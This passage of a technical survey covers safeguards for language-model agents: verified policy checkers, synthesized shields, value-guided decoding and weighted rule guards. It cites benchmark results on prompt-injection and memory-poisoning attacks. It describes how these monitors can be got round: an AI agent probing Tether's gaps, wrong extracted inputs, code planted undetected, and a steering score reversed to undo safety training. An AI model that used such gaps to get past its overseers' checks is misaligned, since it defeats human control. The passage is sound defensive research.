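VeriGuard, from Google, turns a request in plain language into a short Python program and tries to prove the program correct before the agent starts. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write the program together with a contract, which states what must hold before and after the program runs. The model lists ambiguities for the user to resolve, then generates tests and repairs the code until it passes them. Finally, a Python verifier, Nagini, tries to prove

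{C_pre} p {C_post}

The proof must show that if condition C_pre holds when program p starts, C_post holds when it finishes. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the program, up to a set number of times.

For rule 2, the program could take the refund's destination and the original payment method and approve the refund only if they match. Nagini could prove this for all inputs. At run time, however, a language model fills in those inputs from the agent's text. If a customer falsely claims to have paid by PayPal and the model records PayPal as the original method, the verified program approves the wrong refund. Miculicich and colleagues also warn that the user has to check the contract, since a language model wrote it and it may be wrong.

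Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which includes attacks through injected instructions and poisoned memory. Without a defence, 51.9% of attacks on a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent succeeded, and with VeriGuard none did. Formal verification probably doesn't explain this result, because when the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added verification. A language model that judged compliance directly from the same information also stopped every attack, although the agent then completed only 40% of its tasks, compared with 63% under VeriGuard.

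The VeriGuard paper also compares ways of responding to a violation. Telling the agent which policy it had broken and asking for a new plan let 11.9% of attacks through, because the agent could still act unsafely. When VeriGuard also blocked the offending tool call, almost no attacks succeeded.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, comes with more extensive proofs. It guards coding agents that run shell commands, whose text often doesn't reveal what they will do. A Python script, for example, can read a confidential file and send it anywhere. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, where its changes do not affect the real files. It records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and holds back its network traffic. From these records it infers abstract actions such as `read`, `copy` and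 `uploadNet`. If the policy permits them, Tether applies the file changes and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. The first upload should succeed and the second should fail, even though the commands are identical. Tether attaches a sensitivity label to each file, and a copy inherits the label of its source. With σ(f) for the label of file f, the upload rule is

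allow uploadNet(f, host) only if σ(f) is at most Public

After the copy, the report's label is Sensitive, so Tether blocks the second upload. The same rule blocks the upload even if the agent first passes the inventory through ten temporary files. The agent's context also has a label, which rises when the agent reads something sensitive.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The definition that runs is therefore the one the proofs are about. The proofs have two parts:

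- **The policy engine.** Adding permissive rules cannot cancel a denial, no rule can bypass a policy marked as required, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a denied action leaves the labels and privileges unchanged.
- **The policy used in the experiments.** Seven properties hold for every permitted sequence of abstract actions, however long. For example, an agent that starts without secret data never gets any into its context, and one that has seen sensitive or untrusted data cannot gain higher privileges.

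A language model helped write the proofs about the policy, which does not weaken them because Lean checks every step.

No proof covers the step from system calls to abstract actions. If Tether misses a copy, the report keeps its Public label and the verified engine approves the upload. To test this step, Sistla and colleagues generated random file workflows with known data flows, ran them through varied shell mechanisms, and compared the engine's decisions with the correct ones. They also had an AI agent try to get past Tether in ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the team fixed gaps, such as a failure to track hard links, which give one file several names.

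In the main experiment, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two coding benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When Auto Mode also received Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs.

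These runs exclude background processes and database queries, which Tether can block but not analyse. Sistla and colleagues classify 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other as impossible for any formal monitor to judge, because doing so requires understanding content. For example, an agent that plants malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about data flow. The team refined the policy on benchmark runs, so false alarms may be more frequent on unfamiliar work.

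### A synthesized shield for a robot

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, KR 2026) applies the full game construction to a language model's proposals. A person or a planning model gives a simulated four-legged robot a command in plain English, such as to trot slowly and turn left. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates the command into 17 bits that set the foot contacts, gait, speed, turning, crouching and jumping. Another 20 bits describe the robot's conditions, including the terrain, slope, nearby obstacles and battery level.

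The rules include limiting the robot's speed on slippery ground and forbidding galloping on steep slopes. Some depend on earlier behavior, such as a rule that the robot must slow down after moving fast. With so few bits, the game is finite, and an algorithm can solve it in advance for every sequence of surroundings the model allows. The model can also limit those sequences, for instance by assuming that the slope changes by at most two levels per step. The result is a small machine that looks up each proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe, in about a tenth of a millisecond.

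Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps on each of four robot designs. Without the shield, the robots broke the rules 495 times under human commands and 560 times under the planning model. They broke no rules with the shield. In a further test, the planning model received an explanation of each correction and repeated its unsafe proposals about 59% less often.

All of this took place in simulation. The count of zero shows that the shield enforces its formulas on the simulator's readings, but a physical robot also has noisy sensors, and its feet can slip in ways a few bits cannot represent. Rodríguez and Sánchez synthesized a shield rather than a complete controller, partly because the physical world is too complex for a small model.

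### Look-ahead, evidence and verified code

| System | Does it look ahead? | Where do its facts come from? | Is the enforcement code verified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | No | Developers' functions, sometimes a language model | No |
| Agent-C | Partly: some continuation must comply | The trace and the tools' data | No; a paper proof covers the algorithm |
| OpenShell | No | The agent's actual requests | No; the solver checks the policy |
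| VeriGuard | No | A language model's reading of the agent's text | The policy program, but not the extraction of its inputs |
| Tether | Not at run time; proofs cover all sequences in advance | System calls and network traffic | The policy engine, but not the inference of actions |
| SafeTap | Yes, against all surroundings in its model | Simulated sensors | Synthesized from the rules; the synthesis tool has no proof |

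In the locked-order example, an agent that locks the order before verifying the customer may end up unable to comply. AgentSpec would allow the agent to lock the order first unless a developer had foreseen the problem and written a rule against it. Agent-C would also allow it, because it requires only that one compliant continuation exist. MENTOR and a shield synthesized like SafeTap's would block the call.

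Tether doesn't need look-ahead because refusing a command is always safe under its rules. The files and labels stay as they were, and a secret that hasn't leaked remains secret. Refusal is not always safe for the refund agent, because an order already locked stays locked if the agent does nothing.

SafeTap and VeriGuard both use a language model to translate, but they use the translation differently. In SafeTap, the translation is the action that the shield checks. If the model turns "walk" into "gallop", the shield checks the gallop against the sensors, so the mistake may frustrate the user but cannot break a rule. In VeriGuard, the model supplies the facts used in the check, so a mistake can let a forbidden action through.

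Agent-C mostly avoids this problem by querying the database, but some tau-bench actions require the customer's explicit consent, which no database records. Kamath and colleagues therefore gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which logs the customer's approval in the trace. An agent that called this tool without asking the customer would satisfy the formula but break the shop's rule.

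## The case for learned guidance: steering tokens and actions with a trained score

A shield needs someone to state in advance what the agent must not do, and nobody has done this for most of what a shop wants from a refund agent. Experienced staff can usually tell whether a customer's camera is really broken, though few could write down how. But the shop probably has thousands of old conversations and a record of which refunds a supervisor later reversed. A model can learn a score from these examples, and a program can use the score to steer the agent.

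Some requirements are also hard to enforce with rules because no single step breaks them. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, call a constraint "prefix-checkable" if a program can enforce it by never choosing a word that immediately violates it. Metre and rhyme can be enforced this way, but formality and topic cannot, since a letter becomes informal gradually rather than at any particular word. Much of what makes customer service good or bad is not prefix-checkable either.

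Learned guidance is also gentler than a block. It can steer the agent strongly away from an obvious mistake, slightly away from a doubtful step, and hardly at all when every option is fine.

### The value function

To steer an agent, a score has to judge unfinished work. Let x be the task, y₁ … yₜ the output so far, and r a label that is 1 if the finished output is safe and 0 if it is not. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, define the value function as

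V(x, y₁ … yₜ) = P(r = 1 | x, y₁ … yₜ)

where the unmodified model writes the rest of the output. For an agent, the trace takes the place of the text, and the value of a proposed call is the probability that the run ends safely if the agent makes that call and then carries on as usual.

In the locked-order example, a synthesized shield forbids locking the order first, while Agent-C allows it. The value function instead averages over what would happen next. If verification succeeds nine times in ten, and the agent always retries once after a failure and then unlocks the order, locking first has a value of 0.99. If the agent always gives up after one failure, the value is 0.9. The logs already contain customers' typing errors, so nobody has to model them.

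The value of a partial output is also the average of the values one token later, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

V(x, y₁ … yₜ) = Σ p(z | x, y₁ … yₜ) × V(x, y₁ … yₜ, z), summed over every next token z

Several training methods rely on this identity.

### Exponential reweighting

Suppose the values are known. The obvious move is to pick the option with the highest value every time, but that discards everything else the model has learned, such as which call helps the customer. The usual compromise is to maximize expected value minus a penalty for departing from the base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With p for the model's original distribution over the next choice z and q for the new one, the objective is

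J(q) = λ Σ q(z) V(z) − KL(q ‖ p), where KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) log (q(z) / p(z))

The number λ sets how much value counts against the penalty. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, prove that this objective has exactly one solution:

p_λ(z) = p(z) e^(λV(z)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(z) e^(λV(z))

The proof takes a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula gives λV(z) = log (p_λ(z) / p(z)) + log Z. Substituting this into J makes the terms in p(z) cancel, which leaves

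J(q) = log Z − KL(q ‖ p_λ)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never negative and equals zero only when q = p_λ, so J reaches its maximum only there.

In words, the method multiplies each choice's probability by e to the power of λ times its value and rescales. Suppose the refund agent is about to make an unsafe call with probability 0.3 and value 0, or a safe one with probability 0.7 and value 1. After reweighting, the unsafe call has probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7e^λ). If each of the shop's 10,000 daily conversations contains one such decision, the results are:

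| λ | Probability of the unsafe call | Unsafe calls per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 13.6% | 1,362 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 29 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.2 |

The probability never reaches zero for any finite λ the shop chooses, because when it is close to zero, removing the remainder would increase the penalty more than the value.

Under the same formula, a soft shift can leave most behaviour unchanged. Reweighting multiplies the odds between two choices by e^(λ × the difference in their values). If all the options are equally safe, that factor is 1 and the distribution does not change.

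Consider rule 3, which allows a large refund only for a good reason. Suppose the model would refund with probability 0.6 and hand the request to a person with probability 0.4, and handing over has a value of 0.97. For a camera that arrived broken, a refund might have a value of 0.95. With λ at 5, its probability hardly moves, from 60% to 58%. For a customer who changed their mind after eight months, a refund might have a value of 0.2, and its probability falls to 3%. (All these numbers are invented.)

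Einbinder and colleagues also derive a version that departs from the base model only as far as needed to bring the expected value up to a target c. The solution has the same form, except that λ varies from step to step and is zero whenever the base model already meets the target. In the two-call example, the expected value starts at 0.7, so λ is zero for a target of 0.6 and about 2.1 for a target of 0.95.

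In practice the shift affects nearly every token, because estimated values almost always differ a little and a fixed λ responds to even small differences. Einbinder and colleagues compared steering methods on chat data and found that the soft ones often changed responses that would have been safe anyway, making some of them less helpful. They propose replacing the soft shift with a cut-off on the value.

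### Learning a score from finished text

Nobody can compute the value function exactly, because that would mean summing over every possible continuation. FUDGE, which Yang and Klein built to control poems, topics and translations, trains a classifier to estimate it. The method takes finished texts with yes-or-no labels, cuts each one off at every possible point, and gives every fragment the label of the full text. If 70 of 100 texts with the same beginning are labeled yes, the classifier's best prediction for that beginning is its value, 0.7.

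While the model writes, FUDGE multiplies the probability of each of the 200 likeliest next tokens by the classifier's estimate for the text including that token. This is Bayes' rule:

P(next token | text so far, desired attribute) ∝ P(attribute | text with the token) × P(next token | text so far)

Multiplying by V is the same as exponential reweighting with log V as the score and λ set to 1. A token with a value of zero would have no chance of being sampled, but a trained classifier rarely outputs exactly zero, and Yang and Klein say their method cannot fully guarantee the attribute.

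FUDGE was tested on completing couplets by Shakespeare. The second line had to have ten syllables in the right metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. The base model, GPT-2 Medium, never managed this in 154 attempts. A version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time and FUDGE 44%. Shakespeare's own lines passed the same narrow checker 45% of the time. FUDGE's classifier had learned to favour words that make a successful ending possible later. In one completion, the line had to rhyme with "fear". With three syllables left, FUDGE could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

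The inherited labels give the value function only if the training texts resemble what the base model would write. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, object that FUDGE's classifier can learn from one distribution of text and then steer another. Their system, NADO, therefore samples outputs from the base model itself and has an oracle, any program or classifier that returns yes or no, label each finished one. The guided model then draws each token from

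q(yᵢ) = p(yᵢ) × V(text including yᵢ) / V(text before yᵢ)

With exact values, this produces the base model's distribution restricted to outputs that pass the check. In a translation task that required formal English, NADO produced formal sentences more often than FUDGE and scored three points higher on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

Meng and colleagues also show why errors in the score matter more in long outputs. If every estimate is within a factor δ of the true value, the KL divergence between the ideal and the actual distribution over whole outputs is below (2L + 2) log δ, where L is the length. For 100 tokens and estimates within 10%, that bound is about 19, which is too loose to be a useful guarantee. If the estimates also satisfy the averaging identity, meaning each value equals the weighted average of the next ones, the bound drops to 2 log δ, or about 0.19,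 for outputs of any length. NADO's training therefore penalizes violations of the identity.

Controlled Decoding links these methods to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Mudgal and colleagues prove that FUDGE's training procedure approaches the value function when the base model wrote the training texts. They add a second procedure that learns from the averaging identity and can use texts from other sources, provided the base model can supply its next-token probabilities. The resulting scorer is a separate module, and in their tests, one trained with Google's smallest PaLM 2 model also steered two larger ones without retraining.

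### Two small models, and other people's reward models

A score does not have to be a classifier. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tune two small language models, an "expert" on acceptable text and an "anti-expert" on unacceptable text. With P⁺ and P⁻ for their probabilities, the steered distribution is

q(z) ∝ P(z) × (P⁺(z) / P⁻(z))^α

A token becomes more likely if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and α sets the strength of this effect. The method doesn't explicitly estimate how the text will end.

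Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large 10,000 harmless prompts and sampled 25 continuations of each. At least one continuation was toxic for 52% of the prompts without steering and for about 12% with it. Steering made the text somewhat less fluent by an automatic measure, though human raters noticed no difference. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training were enough to match the best earlier method, which is encouraging for developers with only a few hundred bad conversations to learn from. The method also worked on GPT-3 Ada because OpenAI's interface then returned the 100 most likely tokens with their probabilities, which developers can no longer count on.

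ARGS skips the training of a special score and borrows a reward model, the kind of model that developers train on human preferences between complete responses. For each of the k likeliest tokens, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, compute

score(v) = LM(v) + w × r(text so far, followed by v)

where LM(v) is the language model's own score for the token and r is the reward. The program takes the best token or samples among them. On a dataset of questions about helpfulness and harmlessness, this raised the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter model by 19.56%. The reward model that measured the improvement was the one that had done the steering, so that figure could hardly have gone down. GPT-4 offers a more independent check, and judged the steered response better or equally good in 64% of comparisons. Too large a weight w made the text less coherent and eventually lowered even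 the reward.

The weakness of ARGS is that it scores partial responses with a reward model trained on complete ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) shows that such a model may not score partial responses properly, and instead trains one on partial responses, labeled with the preference between the complete responses they came from. *TreeBoN* (2024) reports that when responses ran to more than 128 tokens, the reward for the first third had little correlation with the reward for the whole.

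*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead scores a fragment by its best possible completion. It also avoids running the reward model once for every candidate token, which is the largest use of compute in ARGS. For safety, though, scoring by the best completion is optimistic. A half-finished conversation in which the agent usually goes on to leak an address would score well as long as some continuation keeps the address private. Averaging over the model's usual continuations would reveal the danger.

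More recent work often estimates the score from the language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that encode what it has read so far. A small classifier trained on these, called a probe, can do this with little extra computation. Einbinder and colleagues trained a three-layer probe on responses from open-weight models that a Llama model had labeled as safe or unsafe. Using the probe's estimates, Controlled Decoding raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 90.5% on one dataset, from 76% to 79.5% on a second and from 86% to 88.5% on a third. With standard errors of two to three points, the two smaller gains could be noise. The Llama model that labeled the training data also judged the results.

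### From tokens to whole calls

Token-level steering did little for safety even in its proponents' experiments. When Mudgal and colleagues steered a chat model toward helpful and harmless answers token by token, it improved little over the alternatives. It worked much better to sample several blocks of up to 32 tokens, keep the highest-scoring one, and repeat. Longer blocks generally gave a better trade-off between quality and departure from the base model. Sampling complete responses and keeping the best one worked better still, though it can require many more samples. In a simpler test, where the goal was just to write longer answers, choosing among 6 blocks at a time matched choosing among 50 complete responses.

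A likely reason is that a single token gives little evidence about how a response will end. Mudgal and colleagues found that their scorers agreed with human preferences on complete responses 63% of the time, compared with 71% for an ordinary reward model.

Each tool call an agent makes is a natural block, because it is a complete unit with a consequence. A program can have the model propose several calls, score each one, and run the best, even if the model is closed. Suppose the model proposes the unsafe call 30% of the time and the score always ranks the safe one higher. With eight independent proposals, the unsafe call runs only when all eight are unsafe, which has a probability of 0.3⁸, or about 0.007%. As with exponential reweighting, the probability never reaches zero. Real proposals are less independent, since a model that misreads the customer's message in one proposal will probably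 misread it in the others.

### Steering agents in text games

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) steers agents at the level of whole actions. It uses MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventures in which the player repeatedly chooses from a short list of actions. Annotators marked which actions involve killing, deception, theft and other harms. In one scene, the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his supplies and leave him alive.

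The agents were game players trained by reinforcement learning to collect points, one for each of ten test games. Mujtaba and colleagues trained classifiers on other games to recognize each kind of harm from the scene and the proposed action, with an average accuracy of 89%. They then mixed the two sources of advice:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

P_classifier gives more weight to actions that the classifier rates as harmless. At α = 0 the agent plays as it was trained to, and at α = 1 its actions depend only on the classifier.

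The results below give violations relative to an agent that picks actions at random, which scores 100, and points as a percentage of those available. The fourth row shows an older method that penalizes harmful actions during training.

| Agent | Violations | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 162 | 29.7 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 100 | 15.6 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 95 | 11.9 |
| Penalized during training | 106 | 27.7 |
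| Random | 100 | 12.0 |

Steering removed the extra violations that pursuing points had caused, but at α = 0.5 the agent also lost nearly half its points. Training with penalties reduced violations almost as much, and the agent lost only 7% of its points. Steering was better at reducing the specific harm it targeted. An agent steered away from deception at α = 0.5 scored 79 for deception, compared with 142 for the original agent and 98 for the one penalized during training. Steering also required no retraining, and an operator could change α at any time.

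The mixing formula is partly responsible for this steep tradeoff. At α = 0.5, an action that the agent would choose with probability 0.3 keeps a probability of at least 0.15, however harmful the classifier rates it. Exponential reweighting has no such minimum, so it can suppress one very harmful action with little effect on the rest.

Two results matter for any agent. Less killing and physical harm tended to come with more deception and spying, probably because the games often offer a lie as the alternative to violence. Whoever controls the score can also use it to undo safety training. When Mujtaba and colleagues took agents that had learned to avoid harm and steered them toward causing it, some harms rose close to the level of agents with no such training.

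### Scores for tool calls

The game players chose from a fixed list and called no tools. For tool-using language model agents, the closest counterpart is a process reward model, which scores each step of a run instead of only the outcome. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, January 2026) tested how well such models recognize a good call. Each of its 984 test cases contains the history of a run, a correct next call and a plausible wrong one. The reward model has to pick the correct call, so guessing would be right half the time.

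In one subtle mistake, a user asks an agent to copy some files into a backup folder, and the call names the right files and folder. The call is still wrong because the copy tool only handles files in the current directory, so the agent has to change directory first. A scorer that checks only whether the call matches the request would approve it.

| Scorer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter model trained on tool calls | 78.6% |
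| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 74.4% |
| Process reward models for mathematics or web browsing | 49% to 53% |
| The same 4-billion-parameter model without this training | 49.4% |

A small specialized model can therefore compete with much larger general models from 2025 at a fraction of the cost per call. The test cases come from four older benchmarks, and the small model was trained on parts of two of them. Its average lead over GPT-5 comes entirely from one of those two, where it scored 86% and GPT-5 scored 44%. GPT-5 did better on the other three.

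Scorers trained for other purposes performed about as well as guessing. In a further experiment, the agent proposed eight candidates and the scorer chose among them. Accurate scorers improved the agent's results, but those that had scored below 50% on the benchmark often made them worse than with no guidance.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, published in October, estimate the value function for tool calls directly:

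V(s, a) = P(the task succeeds | situation s, next call a)

They begin with evidence that agents need such guidance before acting. Going back one step could not rescue 95% of the failed runs they examined, and going back four steps could not rescue 76%. Where the logs allowed a comparison between two tools in the same situation, the model preferred the one with the lower success rate 49% of the time, which suggests that its preference was little better than chance at picking the more successful tool.

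A log records only the call the agent made, not what would have happened after a different one. The system, called CITA, therefore gets pairs of calls to compare from three sources. It matches logged runs that reached a similar point and then diverged. It simulates runs on a map of which tools tend to follow which, with success rates drawn at random around the logged ones. It also has a language model predict how the task would continue after each of two calls. CITA uses these pairs to train a scorer to estimate the value of each call and the difference in value between the two. At each step the agent proposes several calls, the scorer multiplies its estimate for each by its confidence in that estimate, and the agent makes the call with the highest result.

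Across three benchmarks and two small open-weight models, CITA completed an average of 49.7% of tasks, 9.9 points more than the strongest earlier method in each setting. The scorer also supplied rewards while the agent was being trained, so not all of the gain comes from steering. Success fell to 43.7% when the researchers stopped the scorer from choosing calls during training runs, and to 38.6% when they left out the simulated runs.

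### From success to safety

The labels in *ToolPRMBench* and CITA record whether a call was correct or a task succeeded, not whether the agent broke a rule on the way. Suppose a customer asks for the status of an order, and the rules require the agent to verify the customer's identity first. An agent that skips verification and opens the order completes the task in one step. A score trained on success wouldn't learn to penalize this and might even rate it above verifying first.

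The same mathematics applies if the value function predicts safety instead of success. A developer can replace the label "the task succeeds" with "the run breaks no rule", train on traces labeled that way, and steer as before. But none of the experiments described here used a safety score to steer a tool-using language model. Einbinder and colleagues used safety scores to steer chat responses, Mujtaba and colleagues used them to steer game players, and the scores that steered tool-using models were trained for success. Together, these results make it plausible that a safety score could steer a tool-using agent, but they don't measure how well it would work. Mudgal and colleagues also advise extreme caution in applying such techniques to safety, because the effects they observed on safety were inconsistent.

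Labels may be hard to collect because the worst mistakes may be too rare in the logs to learn from. NADO addressed the opposite problem, a base model that hardly ever produced an acceptable output. It used a half-trained score to steer the model toward acceptable outputs, collected the results, and corrected during training for the bias the steering introduced. A shop could do the same in a simulator, steering the agent toward violations to collect more of them. Simulated customers who ask for forbidden things, like those in Agent-C's tests, would also produce plenty of bad examples.

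## Designs that combine rules with learned or soft guidance

Several research groups argue for using shields to enforce precise rules, which they do reliably, and learned scores for judgments that nobody has written down as rules. *U-Define* (2026), a paper on planning by language models, proposes the simplest division, in which formal verification enforces the constraints a plan must meet to be acceptable and a language model handles the preferences.

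Some other designs use rules both to block actions and to encourage them. Others use written rules but learn how much weight to give each one, and still others learn a model of the agent and analyse it with exact methods. How much of the shield's guarantee each design keeps depends on which part is learned from data.

### Blocking unsafe calls and boosting useful ones

A shield that only blocks can leave an agent stuck. In one of Anand and colleagues' tests of MENTOR, a user asks for a business-class flight that the company's manual does not allow. AgentSpec's rules blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight. MENTOR, which came out in October 2026, combines blocking with encouragement.

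Its starting point is the manual, which language models translate into formal rules. The paper's main example has three rules and one obligation:

- Check the distance before any booking.
- Do not book flights for distances below 500 km.
- Book business class only for an urgent reason and when no economy seat is available.
- Book the trip before finishing.

An algorithm compiles the ordering requirements into a game, as in shield synthesis. For each state, it marks which tools are unsafe and which are progressing, meaning that they advance an open obligation. The solver Z3 handles constraints on tool arguments, such as the class of a ticket.

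Suppose a user wants to fly from Toronto to Chicago in business class and gives no urgent reason. The run goes as follows:

1. The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule about distances and suggests `check_distance` for this route.
2. The agent tries another booking, which MENTOR blocks for the same reason.
3. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 km, so the ban on short flights doesn't apply. A check for a different route would not have counted, because MENTOR tracks each route separately.
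4. The agent tries to book business class. Booking a flight would now be progress, but the ticket class breaks the third rule. The solver looks for a permitted value, and MENTOR suggests the same call with an economy seat.
5. The agent books the economy seat and receives a confirmation. `done` was unsafe until this point and now becomes the progressing call.

In this version MENTOR only adds text to the tool results. With access to the token probabilities, it can also change them while the model is writing a call. For each possible next token τ, the new probability before rescaling is

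- 0, if τ can lead only to unsafe tool names or completes an unsafe argument
- p(τ) + ηb, if τ continues a progressing call
- p(τ), otherwise

The constant η sets the strength of the boost and was 0.5 in the experiments. The counter b starts at 1 and rises at each step where the agent does not make the progressing call.

Suppose that after step 3 the model gives a second `check_distance` a probability of 0.90, `book_flight` 0.08 and `done` 0.02. (The numbers are invented, and each name counts as one token.) MENTOR masks `done` and adds 0.5 to `book_flight`, and rescaling brings the probability of `book_flight` to 39%. Each time the agent checks the distance again, the counter rises and that probability increases, first to 55% and then to 64%. If the model's own preferences stay the same, the chance that it still hasn't tried to book after four steps is 3%.

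MENTOR adds to probabilities, whereas exponential reweighting multiplies them. The difference is large for calls the model would almost never make. A boost of 0.5 raises a call's probability from 0.1% to 33%, while multiplication would need a factor of about 500 to do the same. Such a boost helps when the model is stuck, but it can do harm when the call was unlikely for a good reason. The boost comes from the same rules as the mask and requires no training.

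The prohibitions keep their formal guarantee that no forbidden call runs if the rules and the labels are correct, because MENTOR also checks each finished call. Whether the agent meets its obligations in time, however, is a matter of probability. MENTOR takes its boost from a method for robots by Anand and colleagues. They prove that a weak enough boost can keep the robot's expected reward as close as desired to the unshielded optimum, provided the robot can get from any safe state to any other. They also prove that the method enforces complete specifications, including obligations, in runs that never end, but a booking agent has a limited number of calls. On one of MENTOR's benchmarks the limit was 40, and MENTOR stopped refusing `done` after 25, whether or not the agent had booked the trip.

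### When advice beats changing the tokens

Anand and colleagues tested both versions on AgentOrca and MANTRA, two benchmarks that check whether an agent completed a task by the prescribed procedure. They ran every task five times and counted it only if all five runs passed. These are the AgentOrca results for four open-weight models:

| Model | Bank, no shield | Bank, token version | Bank, text advice | Healthcare, no shield | Healthcare, token version | Healthcare, text advice |
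|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0% | 43% | 76% | 0% | 59% | 85% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 37% | 63% | 80% | 23% | 79% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 (small version) | 33% | 67% | 80% | 15% | 74% | 82% |
| Qwen3.6 (27 billion) | 82% | 84% | 90% | 87% | 90% | 92% |

With text advice, Llama 3.1 performed nearly as well as the unshielded Qwen3.6, a newer model more than three times its size. Text advice beat the token version for every model in both domains, even though the token version also returns text advice after each call. Changing the tokens must therefore have hurt performance.

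Masking and boosting tokens may have several drawbacks. When a mask prevents the model from writing a forbidden call, MENTOR has nothing to block, so the model doesn't receive the message that quotes the rule and suggests a complete alternative. The boost can also push the model into calls that don't fit its plan. On MANTRA's airline tasks, Llama 3.1 proposed an average of 28 calls per task with the token version and 6 with text advice. The token version also ran without the usual cut-off that keeps a sampler from drawing very unlikely tokens, because that cut-off could have removed the boosted ones.

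On MANTRA, however, the token version worked better than the text version for Llama 3.1. Depending on the domain, the model passed all five runs on 5% to 21% of tasks without a shield, 9% to 36% with the text version and 30% to 57% with the token version. In one task, based on a video game, the model must check the inventory and then treat a patient with low magnesium by giving suitable food. Llama 3.1 offered milk without checking. The text version blocked this and suggested the inventory check, but the model ignored the suggestion, tried another forbidden call, repeated the first one and never treated the patient. The token version prevented the model from writing the call that gives food and made it more likely to write the inventory check. The model then checked, found cheese and gave it to the patient.

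Advice helps only if the model follows it, and the other three models mostly did. In their twelve comparisons on MANTRA, text advice did better in nine, the token version did better in two, and one was a tie. Llama 3.1's weakness can't fully explain its results on MANTRA, since it followed the advice well enough on AgentOrca. The tasks must matter too, though the paper does not establish how.

Text advice also helped two commercial models. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 34% to 61% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 55% to 64%. On the retail tasks, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 21% to 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 23% to 26%. MENTOR did not always outperform other guards. On the company operations tasks, Qwen3.6 succeeded in 84% of single runs with AgentSpec's rules and 79% with MENTOR's advice.

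Because MENTOR controls only tool calls, Anand and colleagues consider it unsuitable for agents that have to talk with people. A refund agent that called the right tools could still promise a customer something the shop doesn't offer.

### Rules with learned weights

MENTOR treats every rule as absolute. This is risky when a program has extracted hundreds of rules from long documents, because one mistaken rule can block a lot of legitimate work. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) keeps the rules but learns how much weight to give each one.

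ShieldAgent uses GPT-4o to extract rules from regulations and company handbooks and write them in temporal logic. The model then splits vague rules into more concrete ones and merges duplicates. ShieldAgent groups the rules by action, so it retrieves only the rules about deletion for an attempt to delete data. When the protected agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent first gathers the relevant facts by searching the history of the run, putting yes-or-no questions to a small fine-tuned model and calling content moderation services. A program then checks each rule against these facts.

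Up to this point ShieldAgent resembles an ordinary shield with a labeler. But a broken rule doesn't settle the verdict. ShieldAgent computes

P(act) = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

where A is the total weight of the rules that hold if the agent takes the action, and B is the total weight of those that hold if it does not. The action passes if

P(act) − P(don't act) ≥ ε

An agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition. If all the rules are prohibitions, the difference is therefore zero at best, and ε has to be negative to leave any tolerance. Here is how a refund would fare with ε at −0.5 and invented weights:

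| Prohibitions the refund breaks | Total weight broken | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Allowed |
| One minor rule | 0.5 | −0.24 | Allowed |
| Five minor rules | 2.5 | −0.85 | Blocked |
| One major rule | 3 | −0.91 | Blocked |

With weighted rules, small violations add up, which a list of absolute rules cannot express. As a rule's weight grows toward infinity, the difference approaches −1 and the rule becomes absolute. Training sets the weights from example actions labeled safe or unsafe. If actions that break a rule are often labeled safe, training lowers that rule's weight.

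Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of about 3,000 recorded runs by web agents on sites for shopping, software development, maps and other purposes. To produce the unsafe runs, they attacked an agent by poisoning its memory or altering the web pages it visited. The results below list the two attacks in that order. In one of the alternatives, GPT-4o checked every rule in turn and raised an alarm if any seemed broken.

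| Guard | Accuracy | False alarms | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
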